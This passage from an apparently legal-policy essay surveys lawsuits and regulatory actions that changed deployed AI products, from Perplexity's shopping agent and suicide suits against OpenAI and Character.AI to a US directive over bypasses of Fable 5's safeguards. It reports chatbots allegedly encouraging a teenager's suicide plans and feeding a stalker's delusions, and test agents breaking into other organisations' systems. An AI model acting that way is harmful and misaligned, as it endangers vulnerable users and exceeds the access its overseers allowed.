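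This standard is unusually practical because the claimant can test it by typing in the obvious names, and the company does not breach it every time a determined user finds a workaround. The Munich judges made a similar suggestion, that responsibility for an infringing answer might pass to a user who deliberately provokes it. The Guangzhou court also limited its order to what the defendant could control. It refused the claimant's request to have Ultraman removed from the training data because the company had rented its image model from another firm and had not trained it.

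A second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou, concerned a platform where users shared small add-on models they had trained to draw the character. In 2024 the courts there held the platform liable for helping its users infringe, ordered it to stop and awarded 30,000 yuan. Complying was easier than in the Guangzhou case because the platform could take down the offending add-ons. In both cases the fix benefits the owner of one character. Neither ruling comes with a published test of the images the websites generated afterwards.

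### A shopping agent in Amazon's store

A complaint about an AI agent may concern what it does on somebody else's website. Perplexity, an AI company, sells a browser called Comet with a built-in Assistant that can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the appeal ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

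Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow such tools in its store. Programs commonly identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, but Perplexity declined to use one that would have identified the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). With such a string, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant on its own, which might have prevented the lawsuit.

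Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction requiring Perplexity to stop Comet's users from taking the Assistant into Amazon's store. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the Assistant and that permission from Amazon's customers made no difference.

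This was probably the easiest order in the group to implement technically. Perplexity could have programmed the Assistant to stop working at one web address, which ordinary software does reliably, without changing how a model writes or draws. The residual rate of violations could have been close to zero.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and set it aside on legal grounds on 4 August. The judges thought Amazon unlikely to prove its case because it is the user who enters the store, with the help of Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously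 ruled on how the hacking statute applies to AI agents.

The judges also found that the other conditions for an injunction, including irreparable harm and the public interest, favoured Perplexity. They worried that a ban would hold back a new technology, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. But they limited the ruling to the facts of the case and left open whether an agent's maker might be liable on other grounds. An agent that works without a user's direction, for instance, might fare worse.

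Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Perplexity had to keep the Assistant out of the store for a short time at most, and Comet's users can keep shopping with it. Amazon may still try to detect the Assistant technically, but without a label it has to distinguish between a customer and a program working in the customer's browser.

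## Suits over injury and suicide, and state suits that ask for safeguards

Parents who sue over a child's death usually complain about months of conversation rather than one false sentence or web address, and they want the company to change how its chatbot treats young or distressed users in general. American families have mostly sued for damages over a faulty product. State governments have since made similar complaints and asked courts to order long lists of safeguards.

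### Garcia's suit against Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to companion chatbots, most of which other users had designed. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had long, intimate conversations with them before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

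Garcia relied on several theories of liability, and each points to a different fix. To prove defective design, a claimant typically describes a safer version that the company could have built, and so proposes a behavioural fix. In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant argues that the company should have told parents and children about the danger, which a prominent notice might satisfy without changing any replies. A negligence claim might lead the company to test its product more carefully before release.

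The design claim can succeed only if a court treats the chatbot as a product. American courts apply product liability to cars and medicines but have generally refused to apply it to the ideas in a book. Character.AI argued that its characters' replies were speech, which its users had a First Amendment right to receive. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. She declined to hold at that stage that the replies were speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

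One trial judge made this ruling on a preliminary motion, before hearing any evidence, and it binds no other court. The line she drew is also hard to apply, because making a character sound human is a design choice that the company carries out entirely in words. The issue is still open. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. If other judges follow Conway, they should find it easier to order an age check than to ban particular replies, because the rule against prior restraints protects only speech.

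### Raine and the later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week. They argued that a safer design was feasible because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

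The Raines wanted damages and an injunction. The injunction would require OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls, alert parents when a child expressed suicidal thoughts, and end any conversation about methods of self-harm. OpenAI would also have to warn users about psychological dependence, submit to quarterly audits, and build in refusals that nobody could get around. An outsider could easily check whether parental controls exist, but the demand for perfect refusals, like any absolute ban, could leave OpenAI in breach even if its fix worked very well.

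In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had evaded its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. But a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between, so a fix should be measured by the rate of dangerous answers that remain, not by the number of good replies.

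Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that seven families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that the attacker had troubling exchanges with ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints by October and then added four. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). California has grouped many of the cases into one coordinated proceeding. No trial verdict or settlement in Raine appears to have been announced by December 2026.

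### What changed, and when

The table sets the main lawsuits and official actions beside changes for minors and distressed users.

| Date | Lawsuits and official pressure | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces a stricter model for minors and a reminder after an hour of chatting |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
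| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI says it will add parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches parental controls on the 29th |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
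| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's limit takes full effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google disclose settlements with several families | OpenAI begins estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18 |
| February 2026 | The suits against OpenAI continue | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, from ChatGPT |

In theory, damages suits should lead to general precautions more often than to changes in one kind of answer. Most of these changes fit that prediction, since they concern who may use the product and what parents can control.

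Judging the lawsuits by dates alone overstates their influence, because safeguards take time to design. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had led it to share its plans sooner, and it launched parental controls 34 days later. The suit may have brought forward the announcement and the launch, but OpenAI had probably already begun the work.

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors is harder to explain as something it had planned anyway, because teenagers were an important part of its audience. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The new California law alone does not explain the decision, since it requires disclosures, break reminders and a procedure for suicidal users but lets minors keep chatting. The Senate bill would have gone as far as the company did, but senators introduced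 it only the day before the announcement. By then, several families were suing Character.AI, and Conway had set Garcia's trial for November 2026. Any of these pressures could have been enough to prompt the decision.

Press coverage and regulators' questions are also partly tied to the lawsuits. Reporters quoted conversations from the families' complaints, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified in the Senate. A suit can therefore influence a company through publicity long before a judge rules.

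Publicity and government pressure can evidently lead AI companies to change their safeguards without a judgment, and sometimes without a suit. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training the chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. It had not faced a wrongful-death suit over those conversations, although a senator had opened an inquiry and New Mexico was already suing over other dangers to children. In February 2026 OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would refer threatening users to the police more often, before the Tumbler Ridge families filed their suits in California.

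Customers may want to keep the behavior that a lawsuit seeks to change. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in early August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because many of them missed its warmth. Families now suing the company describe that warmth as a defect. When OpenAI withdrew the model six months later, it said that few people still chose it. The lawsuits gave it another reason, but the public record doesn't show how much they influenced the decision.

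### Whether the answers improved

In October 2025, OpenAI reported tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 gave answers that met the company's standards in 91 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The update therefore cut failures by more than half, and the comparison is one of the few before-and-after measurements in any of these disputes.

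OpenAI chose the conversations, defined a good answer and graded the results. It also deliberately picked hard cases, so the 9 percent failure rate does not apply to suicidal users in general. But the remaining failures matter because so many people use the product. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

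A fix for one danger may also do little about another. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death earlier that year. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. She died after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and improved its answers about suicide, but neither change was meant to prevent the kind of bad prescription advice the suit alleges.

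### A private settlement and a bankrupt company

Garcia's case never reached trial. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle after mediation, although Harrison Dupré dates the settlement to 2025. Character.AI and Google settled with families in Texas, Colorado and New York at the same time. The parties didn't publish the terms, so the public cannot tell whether Character.AI promised to keep minors out of open-ended chats or only paid. No publicly known court order requires the company to keep that limit on minors in place.

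This matters more now that Character.AI has entered bankruptcy and is looking for a buyer, as it announced on 12 October 2026. Investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023. Disney is to buy some of its assets for $20 million, according to WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets ordinarily takes them free of old claims, and a private promise to one family may not bind the buyer. As a children's entertainment company, Disney has its own commercial reasons to be careful with companion chatbots, but it could change its mind.

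Character.AI blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" for its failure. It had also struggled to earn revenue, so the lawsuits may have contributed to the failure without causing it. Shavell's warning about companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause applies here. Bankruptcy normally halts private suits for damages, but a government can usually continue a case to enforce its laws. Kentucky, which sued Character.AI in January 2026, may therefore still be able to seek an order about the product when an injured family cannot.

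### An order about one ChatGPT account

A woman suing anonymously as Jane Doe obtained a court order much faster. She alleged that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her, that he had used it to harass her, and that he would go back to using it after his release from a mental health facility. She applied for an emergency order on 10 April 2026, in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026). Three days later, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

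OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the judge's order only kept an existing measure in place. The order is precise and easy for OpenAI to follow and verify, but a determined man could open another account or use a different company's chatbot. The judge also did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's answers were defective, which probably helped Doe get an order so quickly.

### New Mexico's order against Meta

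State governments can ask for much more. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over dangers to children on Facebook and Instagram. After a trial of about seven weeks, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a three-week trial without a jury on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as public health. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires whoever caused the nuisance to end it or clean it up.

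On 6 August, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Biedscheid found that they were. He took up a factory analogy from Meta's argument and described the risks to children as emissions that spread into the community. Other companies' platforms and other causes of teenage distress did not excuse Meta, because its platforms were still a substantial cause. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares this reasoning to the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste.

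Meta also relied on Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice had planned for this defence, so it attacked Meta's design choices rather than its role as a publisher. The judge accepted the distinction, which is similar to the one Conway drew in Garcia's case. It is easier to apply to a chatbot, because the replies come from the company's own model rather than from another user.

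Meta must pay $567 million into an abatement fund, far less than the $3.7 billion remedy in the headline of MLex's *Meta says New Mexico's $3.7bn mental health remedy exceeds court's authority*. About three quarters of the fund, $420 million, is for treatment, which may help many teenagers but doesn't change Instagram. Including the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million, less than two days of its 2025 revenue, so the money alone gives it little reason to redesign a profitable product.

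Biedscheid also ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month on its platforms, or about three hours a day. Meta must stop sending minors push notifications overnight and during schooldays, and post monthly warnings about its platforms' risks, according to KANW (2026). Meta must also hide the number of "likes" on a minor's posts unless a parent chooses otherwise, and prevent adults from messaging children they are not connected with. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* reports that the measures run for five years and include safeguards for AI chatbots.

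The chatbots were a small part of a case about social media. The judge's finding on them was brief and relied on Brian Levine, an expert in online child exploitation, who testified that adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions. The order is therefore better evidence that a court will impose detailed safeguards on a technology company than that a court knows how to correct a language model. A tester can see in a minute whether Instagram displays a like count, but would need thousands of varied conversations to check that a chatbot never becomes sexual with a child.

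Nearly all the measures depend on knowing who is a child and who is in New Mexico. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that an internet address usually gives a fair idea of a user's location. Age is harder to determine. The order requires Meta to ask for proof of age from anyone it knows or estimates to be under 13, but federal law restricts collecting personal data from those children. A 15-year-old who has registered as an adult would also avoid the 90-hour limit until Meta's software detected the false age.

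Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures, so it is difficult to prove that it is late. It has said it will appeal, and no published test shows that any of the changes has taken effect. Meta may also change its behaviour because of a separate settlement. On 26 August, 20 days after the New Mexico judgment, it settled with dozens of states (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026) and agreed to sweeping changes for minors (Wilkins, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, 2026). The judgment may have encouraged Meta to settle, but negotiations among so many states would normally have begun well before it. If Instagram becomes safer for teenagers in New Mexico, it will be difficult to separate the effect of the order from that of the settlement.

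### Florida's request to control new models

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation. The case then went to a federal court, so no state judge could consider a safeguard over the summer. The federal court sent it back in September because it lacked jurisdiction, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

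On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists what the state wants. The second and third columns below are inferences about how OpenAI could comply and how someone could check.

| Florida's demand | Likely change | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT | Access rules and age checks | Open test accounts |
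| Collect no data from under-13s without parental consent and other safeguards | Sign-up and data storage | Inspect OpenAI's records |
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy | Advertising and product descriptions | Read them |
| Restrict its human-like manner, including first-person language | System prompt or fine-tuning | Send prompts and count the breaches |
| Stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | System prompt or fine-tuning | First agree on what counts as prolonging |
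| Develop no new models without independent safety guardrails | Training and release procedures | Set a standard and give inspectors access |

The demand about minors applies to a specific group in a specific place, and OpenAI already has software that estimates users' ages. The software would still mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors, and those adults would lose access until they proved their age. The demand about first-person language is easy to test but hard to defend under the First Amendment, because it restricts the words the company's product may use.

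The restriction on new models differs in kind because it doesn't concern any particular output. OpenAI also doesn't train a separate model for each state, so a county court in Florida would in effect be deciding what people can use everywhere. As evidence, the state cites OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' computers, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Those incidents are a good reason to worry about how OpenAI tests its agents, but a judge can't determine from them which guardrails would have prevented the break-ins.

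Uthmeier argued in the motion that OpenAI had invited such restrictions: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Altman's support for slowing down makes it harder for OpenAI to call every restriction unreasonable, but he can want a law that binds all competitors and still oppose an order that binds only his company. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*, note that the case may test how far states can go while the federal government declines to set rules. No ruling on the motion appears to have been published by early December 2026, more than two months after Florida filed it, whereas Doe waited three days for her order about one account.

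Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of advertising a dangerous product as safe and collecting children's data without proper consent. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text in their complaints, and Iowa added a count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Including Florida, courts in nine states could now reach different conclusions about much the same conduct. OpenAI could follow the strictest order everywhere or build state-by-state versions of ChatGPT, and would probably choose whichever cost less.

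### Whether these courts are acting as regulators

Unlike an ordinary regulator, an attorney general who sues must persuade a judge before the company has to do anything. But a judge who sets a monthly time limit for every teenager in a state and supervises it for five years is doing much of a regulator's work.

Biedscheid found support for this in old nuisance cases. In 1974, New Mexico's supreme court upheld an order against the city of Hobbs, whose sewage plant had contaminated groundwater. The city had to install water lines, improve the quality of its treated sewage and connect customers for free, all by a deadline. If a judge can order changes to a water system to protect public health, it seems arbitrary to say that a judge can never order changes to an app. The evidence in the Meta case was also extensive, with a trial transcript of more than 18,000 pages. Meta's lawyers could cross-examine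 the state's experts, which companies usually cannot do when an agency writes a rule.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, also argues that nobody else is acting. He complained that Congress and other legislatures were "sitting on the sidelines", KANW reports. This is a serious point about children who are at risk now, but a weaker basis for legal authority, because a legislature may have chosen not to act.

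The most telling objection is that the court had power only over Meta. Autoplay, endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations were at the centre of the dispute, and critics regard them as some of the most harmful features of social media, but Biedscheid left them alone. He reasoned in the judgment that Meta's competitors use them too, so restricting Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. A legislature or regulator could have restricted every company.

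A trial also may not be able to identify the right numbers. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of digital media, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence against each design feature looks weaker when researchers test that feature alone, because the harm comes from the combination. That makes it hard to justify 90 hours over 60 or 120. An agency would have the same scientific problem, but it could consult other companies, set a provisional limit and revise it for everyone as evidence came in. A court can also modify its order, but usually only after a party asks.

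These objections are stronger against Florida's proposed restriction on new models than against New Mexico's rules for Instagram. Biedscheid rejected a plan to fund 15 years of services, partly because it would have treated harms beyond those that exist today. His reasoning does not bind a Florida court, but it sets a sensible limit on nuisance law. Witnesses could describe Instagram's existing effects on teenagers. A judge asked to restrict a model that OpenAI has not yet built would have to predict its dangers, choose the tests and decide who is independent enough to run them, which is closer to licensing an industry than to deciding a dispute.

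## How regulators have changed deployed models

Regulators have brought about some of the fastest documented changes to deployed models, usually by blocking a product from a market until the company offered concessions. Their formal decisions take much longer and do not always last. For example, a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

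Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models.

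According to Anthropic, the directive restricted who could use the models but did not ask for changes to their behaviour. The talks that followed led Anthropic to work with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive.

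No court order against a chatbot or image generator came with a published residual rate like that one. The rate is Anthropic's own figure, though, and covers a single technique. Testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tried the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the same department had treated the old safeguards as grounds for an emergency.

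The directive clearly caused the withdrawal and probably explains the classifier's timing. Anthropic regarded the reported behaviour as routine defensive work and had little reason of its own to hurry. It also found that every other model it tested could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If that is right, the fix gave Anthropic's customers their model back but made the public hardly any safer. The government has not published evidence to the contrary.

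Because of the fix, lawful users lost access to the model for more than two weeks, and the new classifier now flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The classifier may not stop the next bypass, since Anthropic thinks probably no model can be made fully resistant. The company therefore promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and to share new bypasses and safeguards with it. It is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of bypasses, which might help companies and the government agree on when a finding justifies intervention.

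Anthropic complied but objected to the process. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had described its evidence only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company argued that recalling every developer's models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases.

The legal basis for the directive is still unpublished. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls, which governments traditionally apply to goods and technology leaving the country. Perez notes that an executive order on AI signed ten days earlier gave no authority for the directive and expressly declined to create a mandatory approval process for new models. Yet Commerce Secretary Howard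 Lutnick later announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

### Italy's blocks and fines

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had used much the same method on ChatGPT three years earlier. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a technical fault exposed users' data, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the authority set conditions for lifting the ban.

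Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the changes that Italy's data protection authority required of OpenAI. By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, ask Italian users to declare that they were adults, and let people object to the use of their data. It also had to stop claiming that its contract with users entitled it to train on their data, and rely on their consent or its own "legitimate interest" instead. It had to submit a plan for a proper age check by the end of May and have the check working by 30 September. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and OpenAI said it had "met or clarified" the authority's concerns, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

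Only one of the Italian regulator's terms dealt directly with ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had to provide a way for anyone, including people who had never used the service, to have false personal data in those answers corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. The other terms concerned notices, consent and access, so the effect on the answers was small. OpenAI extended many of the changes to the rest of Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

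In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis and partly for failing to run an information campaign that the 2023 terms required. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Under the EU's privacy law, the authority of the country where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The judge held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm considers this as bad for the authority in practice as losing on the merits.

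After the ruling, the Garante can still use its fastest tool, the provisional measures that any national authority can impose on its own territory for up to three months in urgent cases. A company with a base in Dublin therefore has more to fear from a sudden Italian block than from an Italian fine, although a block is a cruder measure.

The Garante later tested whether Replika's maker, Luka, had done what it promised. Replika is a companion chatbot that can play a friend, therapist or romantic partner, and it had no age check when the Garante blocked it on 2 February 2023. By the end of March, Luka reported that it had added one. In June the Garante agreed to lift the block on six conditions, according to its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). They included a waiting period to stop rejected children from entering another birth date, and a plan for letting users mark replies as inappropriate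 so that Replika would not repeat them. Luka told the Garante in July that it had met all six.

The authority's technical tests found that the age check still had several faults. A child could sign up with a false adult age and then edit the profile without another check, according to IAPP's *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and gave it 30 days to correct the age check and privacy policy. Luka's appeal is pending, according to a note on the Garante's press release about the fine, *AI* (2025). The regulator found a failure that the company's own report had missed or left out, but it did so 20 months after the deadline for the age check.

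Luka also changed Replika's conversations, which is closer to the kind of fix that claimants seek from courts. In February 2023 it removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Some regarded their chatbots as spouses, and many complained so bitterly that in March the company restored the old version for people who had joined before 1 February, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. Users also claimed that the company's advertisements had lured them with promises of sexual content, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. Luka listed the restriction on new users among its measures when it asked the Garante to lift the block, and later promised to block all sexual chats in Italy. The timing suggests that the Italian order contributed to the worldwide change, but Luka may already have had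 doubts about the feature.

If a company does not negotiate, a regulator can block its service, as Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The Garante imposed the ban in January 2025, days after the chatbot became popular, and it was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ban kept the official service out of Italy but did not change the model. DeepSeek had also published the model's weights, so other companies could run copies that the ban did not cover.

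Ireland's Data Protection Commission got narrower results without blocking anything. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on the models' output. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended within about a month. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum page, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before.

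### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further than most courts in acting on models themselves. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had switched on facial recognition for most users without asking and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and every model and algorithm it had developed with users' photos. The company had 90 days to destroy the models and had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so.

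Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It avoids the main difficulty of machine unlearning, because a company that destroys a whole model does not have to work out what the model learned from which photo. But the company also loses everything else the model learned. That may be tolerable for a program that matches faces, but a company with a large chatbot would have to retrain it from scratch. No public FTC settlement has required a company to destroy a leading language model.

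The second well-known order, in December 2023, concerned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company used facial recognition software to compare customers' faces with pictures of suspected shoplifters, and employees followed or accused people the software had wrongly matched. False matches were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The order required Rite Aid to delete the pictures and any models built from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

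Neither order corrected a product still in use. Everalbum had closed its app in August 2020, and the company, by then called Paravision, had released a newer model that it described as free of Ever users' data. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the cameras more than three years before the settlement. The orders mainly kept both companies from going back to the old systems, much as the Munich ban on Google guards against repetition. Outsiders also have to take a sworn statement of deletion largely on trust, because a copy of a model is easy to hide.

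### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office, in steps of increasing severity.

1. It can require the developer to hand over technical documents and other information.
2. If the documents do not settle the question, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access, which may extend to the source code.
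3. It can require the developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a danger if the tests raise serious concern about large-scale harm in the EU. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A developer may offer commitments first, and the Commission can make them binding.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving false information or refusing access can also lead to a fine.

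These powers are better suited to dangers posed by a whole model than to a single wrong answer. Most of the duties concern documentation, copyright policy and, for the most powerful models, testing and security, and none requires a developer to stop its chatbot from insulting a particular shop.

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission a different set of tools for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company disobeys a decision. For a company with €10 billion a year in turnover, that would be

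5% × (€10 billion / 365) ≈ €1.37 million a day

That is nearly fourteen times the daily penalty in the Amsterdam order, and the Act has no overall cap like the order's €10 million. On the earlier assumptions, with a 30 percent chance of proof, a company that spent €5 million on a fix would recover the cost in about twelve days through the expected penalties it avoided. But the Commission must first reach a decision that the company can disobey, and in the Grok case it had not done so after ten months.

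The European Commission may first use its new powers under the AI Act in response to attacks by AI agents rather than chatbots' answers. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's agents attacked three other organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg article saying that formal investigations could open in December or January, but the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

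The Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the rules apply to models that escape a test. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute this. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's position would be stronger if the agents ran on models already on sale. Perez notes that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, so an order could only improve how the companies contain later tests.

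### A proposal to make the government go to court

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. They also disliked that it would override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

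A hearing would have supplied much of what was missing in June, because the government would have had to name its legal authority and show its evidence to a judge, and Anthropic could have presented its own test results. The hearing could have been quick, since Jane Doe got her order about one ChatGPT account in three days.

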